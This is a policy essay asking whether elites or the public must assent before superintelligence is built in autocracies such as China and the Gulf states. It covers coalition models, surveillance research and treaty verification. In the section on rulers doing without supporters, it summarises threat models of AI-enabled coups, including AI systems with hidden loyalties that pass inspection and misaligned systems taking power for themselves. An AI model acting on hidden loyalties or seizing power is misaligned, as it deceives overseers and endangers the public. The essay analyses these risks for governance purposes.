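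The licence gives the US government no control over Gulf investment either. MGX has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. Gulf investors probably contribute more to frontier AI by funding these companies than by training models at home. But no Gulf investor owns as much as 5% of Anthropic, and the company could probably replace any that refused to invest.

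### Managers, suppliers and engineers

A fund manager in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi can advise against a project or delay payment, and a ruler who values his judgement may listen, but the manager has little protection if the ruler insists. Outside customers are freer to refuse. Humain wants signed contracts before it builds, so that it can borrow against them and rely less on its shareholders. Nebius, a foreign cloud company, has made a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 megawatts at a planned Saudi site, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). If such customers stayed away, the crown prince would have a weaker reason to build, though he could still pay for construction with oil money.

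Nvidia could stop a project by refusing to sell, but it earns money from every chip and has no evident reason to refuse. OpenAI would be easier to replace as a customer or a supplier of models. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* reports that Humain already has an agreement with the French company Mistral to develop AI for Saudi Arabia and the region. An American company that withdrew on its own might lose the business to a competitor, whereas a refused licence would stop all American chip suppliers.

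The table gives judgements on a large computing project run by G42 or Humain.

| Group | Can it start the project? | Can it stop it? | Can the ruler replace it? | Does the project need it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tahnoon bin Zayed | Yes | Probably, unless the president insists | Yes, perhaps at a high price | His companies and funds, at present |
| Saudi princes outside the crown prince's circle | No | No | Yes, and he has detained some | No |
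| Fund managers | With the ruler's backing | They can delay it | Yes | Their work, but no particular manager |
| American officials | No | Yes, by withholding new chips | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | Yes, by refusing to sell | Not with an equal supplier | Yes |
| OpenAI and other customers | They can propose one | They can leave and weaken its finances | Often | For income more than construction |
| Hired engineers | No | Only if many leave together | Individually, yes | Yes, as a group |

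Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, previously ran Rakuten Mobile, a Japanese phone company, and could presumably find work elsewhere. Foreign engineers in the Gulf can also go home. But the removal of G42's Chinese staff suggests that G42 can lose a whole group of workers and carry on if it has time to replace them. It would struggle most to replace the engineers who design Nvidia's chips and train OpenAI's models, and they work for American companies.

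## Whether AI would let a ruler do without supporters

Mohammed bin Salman replaced rival princes with managers who depend on him, but like every other ruler, he still needs soldiers to guard him, police to make arrests and officials to collect revenue. If AI systems did enough of this work, a ruler would need fewer people's support, and fewer people could refuse him.

### Orders need people to carry them out

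Armies, police forces and intelligence services restrain a government in two ways, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI takes over their roles. They can overthrow the government or stand aside while others do, so the government has to avoid antagonising them or badly harming the part of the population they come from. Whole forces or individual officers can also refuse particular orders, as some Chinese generals did for a time in 1989.

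Automation would weaken both restraints. A ruler could use armed drones against a crowd instead of soldiers who might have relatives in it, and better surveillance would help the ruler find plotters before they act.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways in which advanced AI could let a very small group take power. A political or military leader could replace his staff with AI systems that obey only him. Developers could give AI systems hidden loyalties, so that they pass inspection but later serve someone nobody suspected. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to outplan and outfight everyone else.

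Obedient AI systems would mainly help a ruler against his own supporters. Systems secretly loyal to a company founder or a senior engineer could help that person against the ruler, and exclusive access to the systems would help whoever controls the project. A ruler who leaves a frontier AI project to a brother or a founder therefore has to trust him a great deal.

### What elites would be approving

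Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a ruler needs ten supporters today but would need only two once an advanced AI system worked. None of the ten knows which two the ruler would keep, so each has an 80% chance of losing his place. In the earlier example, the monarch's supporters each received 50 a round. If we treat a round as a year, each expects to lose 40 a year. The party leader's supporters each received only 1, so each expects to lose 0.8 a year.

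Once the system worked, the ruler could break a promise to keep paying all ten supporters, so they would want the money in advance. If people value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, losing 40 every year from next year onwards is equivalent to losing 360 today. The monarch's ten supporters would want 3,600 between them, but his treasury holds only 1,000. The party leader would owe 72, which he could easily pay.

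On these assumptions, supporters who are hard to replace have the strongest reason to refuse, and the ruler cannot afford to buy them off. Those who are easy to replace have less to lose and will settle for less. Saudi Arabia before 2015 was closer to the first case, while China and Saudi Arabia today look more like the second. In both cases, supporters have more than money at stake, because a dictator's former ally may also lose his freedom.

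Elites who assent to superintelligence may thus be giving up their own leverage. This gives them a selfish reason to refuse, even if they think the risk of extinction is negligible and don't care what happens to the public.

A ruler's supporters may not notice that AI could replace them, because the decisions they are asked to make will be about chips, data centres and software. A police minister who buys a system that does the work of half his officers will probably see a saving in his budget, and he may not ask why the ruler would still need him. If the system has a hidden loyalty, even a careful inspection might not reveal it.

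There is no public record of a senior official in China or the Gulf objecting to AI on the ground that it would let a ruler do without supporters. This silence is weak evidence that officials aren't worried, because objecting would tell the ruler that they expect to need leverage against him.

### The first to object

Elites who saw the danger would still have a collective action problem, because the ruler can remove the first person who objects while the others watch. If one of the monarch's ten supporters keeps quiet and nobody else stops the project, he has a one-in-five chance of keeping his 50 a year, for an expected value of 10. If he objects and enough colleagues join him, the project ends and he keeps the full 50. If they don't join him, he loses his place. He should object if he thinks the chance that enough colleagues will join him is above 20%.

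That threshold is low only because he would lose no more than his job if he failed. If he would also go to prison, and he counts prison as a loss of 200, the chance of success has to be above 84%. He would also much rather a colleague acted first, since he keeps his 50 if the colleague succeeds and risks less if the colleague fails.

A ruler can make joint action even harder by introducing the technology in steps. If he automates the border guards this year and the city police next year, the head of the army may be pleased to see two rivals weakened. By the time the ruler automates the army, the people who might have supported its head can no longer threaten the ruler.

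Supporters would also have to act against the ruler before his AI system worked, when they had the least evidence that it was dangerous to them. In the earlier example, four men with a combined power of 22 could remove a ruler with a power of 20 if they trusted one another. If an AI system raised his power to 23, they could no longer remove him, even if he had dismissed none of them.

The models that Egorov and Sonin survey give reasons to expect that supporters would either stay silent or revolt. In one, members of an oligarchy who don't run it would rather keep their incomes than challenge the system. But Egorov and Sonin note that subordinates organise coups when they fear that the dictator sees them as a threat. A ruler who announced that he would soon need nobody might therefore provoke the coup he was trying to prevent. He has good reason to keep such plans to himself, or to assure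 each supporter privately that he will be one of the two who stay.

### What facial recognition did in China

All of this is extrapolation, since no ruler has visibly dropped part of his coalition because AI could do its work. The closest evidence is about Chinese police forces, which bought facial-recognition systems in large numbers in the 2010s. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied these purchases using 9,267 episodes of unrest reported in the news between 2014 and 2020 and about three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019.

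Beraja and colleagues first tested whether unrest led the police to buy more facial-recognition AI. When unrest in a prefecture, a unit of local government below the province, rose by one standard deviation, police purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest. Since something else might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, they then used only the variation in unrest that they could predict from local weather and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. This estimate was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38.

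It was harder to test whether the systems worked, because places with more unrest buy more of them, and a simple comparison could make them look useless or even harmful. Beraja and colleagues instead tested whether weather that tends to bring unrest brought less of it where the police already had more AI. An extra standard deviation of accumulated facial-recognition AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. When they measured AI and high-resolution cameras together, the reduction was at least half.

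Cameras alone made no measurable difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. The lack of effect from other bodies' AI makes it less likely that the main result merely reflects better-run local governments. However, the estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a standard error about half its size in the basic version.

Beraja and colleagues also found that, a year after buying the systems, police departments hired fewer people and more of the new recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. This is direct evidence that AI can replace some of the people who carry out a ruler's orders, although the police still needed skilled staff to use it. Patrol officers are not in the winning coalition, but their commander might be, and he matters to the ruler largely because they obey him. Having fewer officers could weaken him, though the study did not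 measure this.

The study also did not measure threats from inside the regime. Its data on unrest cover protests, demands and threats that reached the news, and a plot between two generals would not appear there. Beraja and colleagues caution that their findings don't show that China owes its stability mainly to AI. The facial-recognition systems they studied could not run a ministry or command troops.

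### False alarms and missed threats

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) doubt that prediction can ever give a ruler secure control over a population. Any system that labels people as risky needs a threshold. With a low threshold, the police catch more opponents but also harass more innocent people, who then have a grievance. Raising it spares some innocent people but lets more real opponents escape notice. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

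The dilemma is worse when serious opponents are rare. In their example, a 99% accurate system scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It will probably catch nearly all ten, but it will also wrongly flag 1% of the other 999,990, or about 10,000 people. Only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. The police can ignore the alerts, act on them and anger thousands of families, or pay people to check them. Checking takes time and requires some of the staff that the system was supposed to replace.

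Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate their case when they claim that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, because at 99.999% accuracy the same scan would produce about ten false alarms. Their other arguments are stronger. People who learn which signals the police look for stop giving them, for example by using coded language or leaving their phones at home, so a system trained on last year's behaviour performs worse. Local officials hide or inflate alerts depending on whether their superiors want stability or vigilance. Companies that sell the systems exaggerate how reliable they are.

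But the arithmetic protects a ruler's own elite much less. Suppose ten of 200 senior officials are plotting against him. A system with 99% accuracy would again catch nearly all of them and wrongly flag only about two of the other 190. A ruler willing to purge half his high command could tolerate two mistakes. There have been too few plots to train such a system well, so 99% is optimistic. Still, Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is better at tracking known individuals in controlled settings than at finding unknown opponents among millions. Surveillance could therefore weaken the people able to refuse a ruler well before it gave him control over the public.

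A surveillance system can also strengthen the local officials who operate it. During China's zero-Covid policy, a phone app gave each resident a green, yellow or red health code that determined where they could go. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned some bank customers' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. These local officials were using a tool meant for the central government's health policy to hide a scandal.

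When large crowds did gather, rulers still needed people who were willing to shoot. Iran had installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but the cameras did not prevent the mass protests of January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

China also still relies on people for control. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) points to the country's dense network of neighbourhood committees, party cadres and local police stations. It also reports that recorded dissent has kept rising as digital surveillance has spread. This can be consistent with the results in *AI-tocracy*, because surveillance may prevent some protests while unpaid wages and land seizures cause more. Carrozza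 and colleagues expect AI to help governments that are still becoming authoritarian more than established dictatorships, because these governments can now buy much of what China took decades to build.

To do without supporters, a ruler would need AI that could watch people, use force reliably, and administer a country. The evidence from China and Iran is almost entirely about surveillance.

### The people a ruler would need instead

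A ruler who replaced soldiers with machines would depend on whoever supplied and maintained them. Many governments already buy surveillance AI abroad. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) counts 1,636 international deals for facial-recognition AI from 2008 to 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, and the United States was second with 215. Autocracies and weak democracies accounted for 44% of China's deals and 24% of America's. These countries were especially likely to buy from China in years of unrest. With 36 exporting countries, a ruler could probably find another seller if one refused. He would have far fewer alternatives for advanced chips, as the Gulf monarchies have found.

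Data-centre operators and model engineers could have more lasting influence than chip suppliers. Chips keep working after delivery, but somebody has to keep the power and cooling on, repair faults and update the models. Few people in most countries can do this work, so they would be hard to replace. A party leader with ten supporters who cost little to keep loyal might end up with a small coalition that costs much more, like the monarch's. *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja and colleagues, suggests that an autocrat's lasting demand for the technology may even make his promise not to seize AI companies' property more credible.

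But engineers would have less power than generals. A general can refuse an order and remove the ruler who gave it, while engineers who shut down a system have no troops to protect them afterwards. They are also few enough for a ruler to pay them well and watch them closely, and the reported controls on DeepSeek's staff show how that might begin. AI that could replace an army could probably do much of the engineers' work too, so their influence might last only a few years.

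The ruler would also have to rely on the AI itself. A commenter discussing *AI-Enabled Coups* on the forum LessWrong argued that anyone who used AI systems to seize power would have to trust them, and could not easily have people control them at the same time. Systems with goals that their developers never intended could then take power for themselves much more easily.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) similarly argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because even the harshest police cannot threaten software into obedience. It adds that automation will leave these states with many redundant and disaffected citizens. Those citizens seem less of a danger if machines have replaced the soldiers too, since angry crowds are most dangerous to a government when its troops won't fire on them.

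A ruler has his own reason to refuse superintelligence, because it would be hard to control. He can bribe a general, arrest him or watch the general's family, but none of these methods works on an AI. A ruler who understood this might keep some human commanders as a check on the AI, and those commanders would keep some of their power to refuse him.

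## Should the condition ask for elite assent or public assent?

If a few people around an authoritarian ruler can still refuse him, campaigners against superintelligence could seek their agreement instead of the public's. That would make sense for imposing and maintaining a ban, because these people command the police and decide whether foreign inspectors may enter a data centre. It makes much less sense for lifting a ban, which is what the buy-in condition governs. Officials who agreed to lift one would accept a risk on behalf of more than a billion people who had no say.

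### The case for asking elites

A prohibition needs people who can carry it out. In China, somebody would have to order a company to stop a training run, send officers if it refused, and open the army's computing centres to inspection. Ordinary citizens can't do any of this, however many of them want a halt.

Several senior figures have voiced the worries that campaigners would appeal to. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the institute behind the draft treaty, lists their statements. Ding Xuexiang, who chairs the party's science commission, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", a large, obvious danger that everyone ignores. Andrew Yao has called for attention to existential risks. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI could cause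 human extinction. At home, in the state-run China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng discussed superintelligence and the call to prohibit it with a commentator from the party's main newspaper, under a headline recommending "better slow than sorry". But MIRI picked encouraging statements because it wants a treaty, and Ding was asking for international rules, which need not include a halt.

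Elites would also die in a catastrophe that killed everyone, so they have a selfish reason to be careful. But they would take more of the gains than the public while sharing the harm equally. Suppose a successful project is worth 50 to an insider and 2 to an ordinary citizen, and each values staying alive at 200. The insider gains on average if the chance of extinction is below 20%, since an 80% chance of gaining 50 balances a 20% chance of losing 200. The citizen's limit is about 1%. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. At that level, on these invented values, a perfectly selfish insider would go ahead and a perfectly selfish citizen would refuse.

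### Objections and replies

Elite assent doesn't serve the condition's purpose. In the press release by Hardin, Yoshua Bengio asks for the public to have "a much stronger say in decisions that will shape our collective future", and an agreement among a dozen officials gives the public no say. The best reply is that nobody can currently obtain valid public consent in China, so anyone who insists on it must either leave the ban in place indefinitely or accept a staged referendum.

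That reply works for imposing a ban. A government doesn't normally need everyone's consent to refrain from exposing them to a new danger, although a ban would also do harm, such as delaying or preventing medical discoveries. The reply doesn't work for lifting the ban, because being unable to ask people is no reason to treat them as having agreed. Taking consent seriously may therefore require keeping the ban indefinitely.

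Another objection is that a ruler or a company can buy elite assent. The ruler in the earlier example paid each supporter 18 to put up with a project they feared. But governments that want a halt can pay too. Scher and colleagues propose attracting reluctant states with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and using sanctions if that fails. Elites who expect AI to make them dispensable may also want more than the ruler can afford. Still, a supporter who is paid to back a halt may accept a higher offer to end it. The payments would also have to continue throughout the halt, which Scher and colleagues think could last decades.

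Rulers also punish refusal, so someone who assents may not have been free to refuse. Campaigners can reduce this problem by asking early. Chinese officials argued openly about suspending the atomic bomb in 1961, and experts could recommend delaying the Three Gorges Dam before the leadership had committed to it. An official who wants a halt can still quote Xi Jinping's warnings about losing control, because Xi hasn't publicly committed China to building superintelligence.

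Finally, elites make many of their agreements in private, so outsiders may not know whether a committee agreed, what its members understood by the agreement, or whether they have since changed their minds. A good reply is that foreign governments don't need to know what a committee thinks if they can see what its data centres are doing, but then the value of elite assent depends on inspection.

### Can mass opinion restrain an autocrat?

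Citizens who cannot vote can still frighten a government. China abandoned its zero-Covid policy within weeks of street protests in November 2022, although the virus was already spreading out of control and the economy was suffering. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's data on institutional change also suggest that rulers respond to threats from the masses. If most Chinese people came to hate AI, Xi might slow it down.

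People usually protest against harm they have already felt, such as unpaid wages or a lockdown. A training run inside a guarded building causes no visible harm until it is too late, so fear of unrest is more likely to limit how companies use AI than what they train. Job losses could lead to protests, but fewer than 10% of Chinese respondents in a 2026 University College London survey worried that AI would make it harder to find a job, according to the South China Morning Post.

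In Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, over 85% of the people surveyed in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, while under 45% of Americans did, according to Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*. The article warns that for people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, optimism and fear can look the same from outside. For example, a worker might rush to learn the new tools because she fears what happens to those who don't.

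A reliable comparison of Chinese elite and public opinion would ask both groups the same questions. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) did this for the United States, with a survey of 5,410 adults and another of AI experts. The two groups differed widely in their enthusiasm, but both wanted more personal control over AI and worried that regulation would fall short. No equivalent survey of Chinese officials, or even of Chinese AI scientists, appears to have been published.

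The closest substitute is a survey by Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, whose graduates often become influential. Corvino and Li compared the students' answers with earlier polls by other organisations. The figures for the wider Chinese public come from Ipsos and the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing organisation that Zeng Yi runs.

| Opinion | Elite students, 2024 | Wider Chinese samples | US adults |
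|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more good than harm | 80% | 78% | 35% |
| Support for a six-month pause in developing large AI systems | 35% | 27% for systems beyond GPT-4, and another 6% for all large models | 51% to 61% |
| AI could threaten the human race | 17% | No figure | 44% think it at least somewhat likely |

On the first two questions, the students' answers are close to those of other Chinese respondents and far from those of Americans. But the pollsters used different wording in different years, and students are not yet officials. The students also gave their WeChat IDs to get paid, which Corvino and Li acknowledge could have made some of them careful. 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, which was also a safe answer to give. The survey is reasonable evidence that educated young people in Beijing don't share Zeng's fears, but it is little evidence of what the Politburo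 thinks.

If these polls are roughly right, the Chinese public might agree to lift a ban sooner than scientists such as Yao and Zeng would, which would be awkward for the campaigners. People who like today's AI may not want superintelligence, and they might answer differently after hearing the case against it. Still, anyone who favours asking the public because it will be more cautious has evidence for that in America but not in China.

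### Legitimacy and enforcement

The buy-in condition could make the decision to build superintelligence legitimate, which requires that the people it would endanger have a real chance to refuse. It could also make a restraint enforceable, so that those who want to break it either can't or would lose by trying.

Soviet history suggests that elite assent can sometimes make a restraint hold without making it legitimate. Soviet leaders signed the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere without asking their citizens. They never tested there again, even after Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power the following year. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the convention against biological weapons, again without asking its citizens, and then secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme.

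The two treaties differed in how easily other countries could catch a violation. Foreign instruments could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from thousands of kilometres away, whereas the biological weapons convention provided for no inspectors. The test ban also required the Soviet Union to give up less, because it could go on testing underground. A halt to frontier AI would leave a government no comparable way to continue, so its leaders might be more tempted to cheat.

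Legitimacy can still help with enforcement. Scher and colleagues include whistleblowers among the ways to find hidden chips, and an engineer who thinks the ban protects her family has more reason to report a secret cluster than one who sees the ban as a bargain between rulers. In China she would risk a long prison sentence by reporting it, so legitimacy may not help much there.

If a ban depends only on elites' assent, they can also end it. Scher and colleagues want changes to require the agreement of few parties, so that the treaty's Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, can respond quickly. Speed is useful if better algorithms make it necessary to lower the limit on training, but the two governments could just as quickly raise or drop the limit. A sensible treaty might therefore let the council tighten the rules by itself but require evidence of public support before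 relaxing them.

### The Trump–Xi understanding of November 2026

Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (Anews, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026). The Trump administration uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", to mean AI in general, so the understanding covers systems that armies already use. According to VOA, neither government included the understanding in any written statement after the talks.

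In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent first applies the requirement for human involvement to "any military decisions", but later says that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the second version, an officer could approve an operation and then let software choose every target. Trump was no more precise, telling NBC that he and Xi both thought some minimum limits on the technology would be good but had not discussed definitions, according to 張, in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

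The official Chinese account doesn't confirm a military pledge. Xinhua reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times, without mentioning the armed forces. He had made a similar general appeal at the White House in September, according to Xinhua. Outsiders can't tell whether Xi gave a private promise that his officials chose not to publish or Bessent described a familiar phrase as an agreement.

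The leaders could have written it down, as Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did on the same trip when they issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In September, the White House had published a fact sheet on the AI dialogue and incident channel, although Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. According to MIRI, Xi had also publicly agreed with Joe Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

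No military officer appears to have taken part in the Shenzhen talks. UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* names eight officials who accompanied Xi, including Cai Qi, He Lifeng and the head of the state planning agency, but no army officer. Its American list includes nobody from the Pentagon. Xi can give the army an order without bringing a general to the meeting, but nothing published so far shows that he has given one. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

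The two governments trusted each other no more than before. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's own department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

Xi's agreement would count as assent if the Chinese army now keeps people involved in decisions that it would otherwise have automated. There is no public evidence of that yet.

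### Four designs and three events

A government seeking Chinese elites' assent to a halt on superintelligence could ask for the leader's word, a Central Committee vote, separate signatures from several bodies, or elite agreement combined with some measure of public opinion. The table gives judgements on how each would fare if the leader changed his mind, purged an official who had agreed, or was replaced.

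| Design | Leader changes his mind | He purges an assenting official | A successor takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's word | The halt ends, perhaps unnoticed | Little effect | Lapses unless he renews it |
| Recorded Central Committee vote | He would probably win a second vote, but has to hold it | The resolution survives with less weight | He must reverse it openly or ignore it |
| Sign-off by party, army, security and science bodies | Delays him only if their heads are independent | The new head has to sign again | Best chance of restraining him |
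| Elites plus a public measure | Delays him if foreign governments insist on a new survey | The survey result stands | Foreign governments can ask for a new survey |

The leader's assent is the quickest to obtain. Xi could probably order a halt on his own authority and withdraw the order just as easily. If the agreement were as vague and unwritten as the November understanding, he could break it and deny having done so. Purging He Lifeng, Bessent's usual counterpart, would leave the agreement formally intact but remove an official who knew what the two sides had meant by it.

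Succession is the greater weakness. Xi is 73 and Trump's term ends in January 2029, so no personal promise can cover a halt that lasts for decades. A leader's promise could still be useful for a few months while negotiators write something more durable.

A recorded vote would at least give outsiders a text and a date. But a record with names would identify any member who votes against the leader, and this committee declared itself unanimous in October 2026 at a meeting that confirmed 33 expulsions. Publishing only the totals of a secret ballot would work better. The Three Gorges vote shows that published totals can reveal doubt even when that doubt doesn't change the outcome.

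The vote would do little to restrain a leader who changed his mind. In 2018 the National People's Congress voted 2,958 to two, with three abstentions, to remove the two-term limit on China's presidency, which allowed Xi to stay on. If a constitutional limit fell that easily, a resolution on AI would too. The vote would still give foreign governments warning if the leader held a second one to reverse it, but they would have less warning if he simply ignored the first.

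Separate sign-offs would add little at present, though they seem the strongest design in theory because each body could refuse to end the halt. Xi could sign for both the party and the army, and Ding, his former secretary, would sign for the science commission. If Ding wants what Xi wants, Tsebelis's absorption rule applies and Ding's signature adds nothing. A body of scientists might be more independent. The Carnegie Endowment names Yao, the former diplomat Fu Ying and the State Council adviser Xue Lan among the experts in the safety association CnAISDA, but CnAISDA has no known power to withhold anything from the leadership.

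Sign-offs would be more useful as declarations. The army and the security ministry could each have to list the chips and computing centres they control, and inspectors could compare the lists with what they found. Officials should sign on behalf of their office, and whoever replaces a purged official should have to sign again within, say, 90 days. Foreign governments would know from a missed deadline that something had changed. Without such a rule, a general's disgrace could discredit everything he had signed.

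Separate bodies have their best chance of restraining a leader when a successor takes over. He would not yet have filled them with his own people, and he might need their support against rivals. In Svolik's terms, the dictatorship could be contested again for a few years. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in such a system.

The fourth design adds the public, which requires a way to measure opinion that lets people answer honestly. One method is the list experiment, in which a pollster gives half the respondents three harmless statements and asks only how many they agree with. The other half get the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "China should never build superintelligence". If the first group agrees with 1.6 statements on average and the second with 1.9, about 30% agree with the sensitive one, and the pollster doesn't know who they are.

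A list experiment protects respondents but doesn't give them uncensored news, and the government could still forbid the survey or invent its results. Xi could also ignore them. The results could have some force if the treaty required independent evidence of public support in both countries before the council relaxed the ban. The American government could then refuse to relax it when the Chinese public objected. But this veto would depend on a foreign government, and Beijing would call it interference. The requirement also offers no protection if the public is enthusiastic, or becomes so after a year of state propaganda, which a successor who wanted to build could start.

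None of the four designs would reliably hold Xi to a halt he no longer wanted. Votes and sign-offs would mostly make it harder for him to end the halt quietly.

### Would verification matter more?

Verification probably matters more for enforcing a treaty than whose assent the treaty obtains. Even a sincere promise may not outlast the person who made it, and an insincere one is tolerable if inspectors can catch cheating in time. Scher and colleagues design their treaty for governments that don't trust each other. Intelligence agencies would look for chips through supply records and electricity use, and each side could check the other independently. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips.

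How much this protects anyone depends on where the chips are. Suppose each H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly half its rated maximum. A cluster of 16 chips, the largest the draft allows outside monitored sites, would need about four years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, the threshold for the prohibition. A government that expelled the inspectors from a site with 10,000 chips could finish the same run in a little over two days. Such a run wouldn't by itself produce superintelligence, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set their limit low. But if a leader with many chips changed his mind, other governments could have very little time to respond.

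Scher and colleagues want to develop tamper-resistant controls built into the chips. If a chip needed regular permission from both governments to run large jobs, the leader would gain much less by expelling the inspectors. But better algorithms would erode this protection over time. Inspectors also can't watch researchers as easily as they can count chips, so a halt would still need some cooperation from the researchers.

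The November understanding would be much harder to verify than a limit on training, because an officer who considers each recommendation carefully would leave the same record as one who approves them all without reading them. Even if Xi, the army and the public had all sincerely agreed to it, American inspectors would struggle to tell whether Chinese commanders were complying.

Verification also needs assent, because somebody has to let the inspectors in and keep letting them in. In China that means Xi and whoever controls each site. The most useful officials to persuade may be those who run data centres for the army or the security services, since they could hide chips from Xi as well as from foreigners. Sheehan doubts that the two governments will make reciprocal promises, and he expects the most important actions on AI safety to be domestic, at least for now. In that case, Chinese regulators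 would have to want a limit on dangerous training for China's own reasons, and foreign inspectors might never be able to check it.
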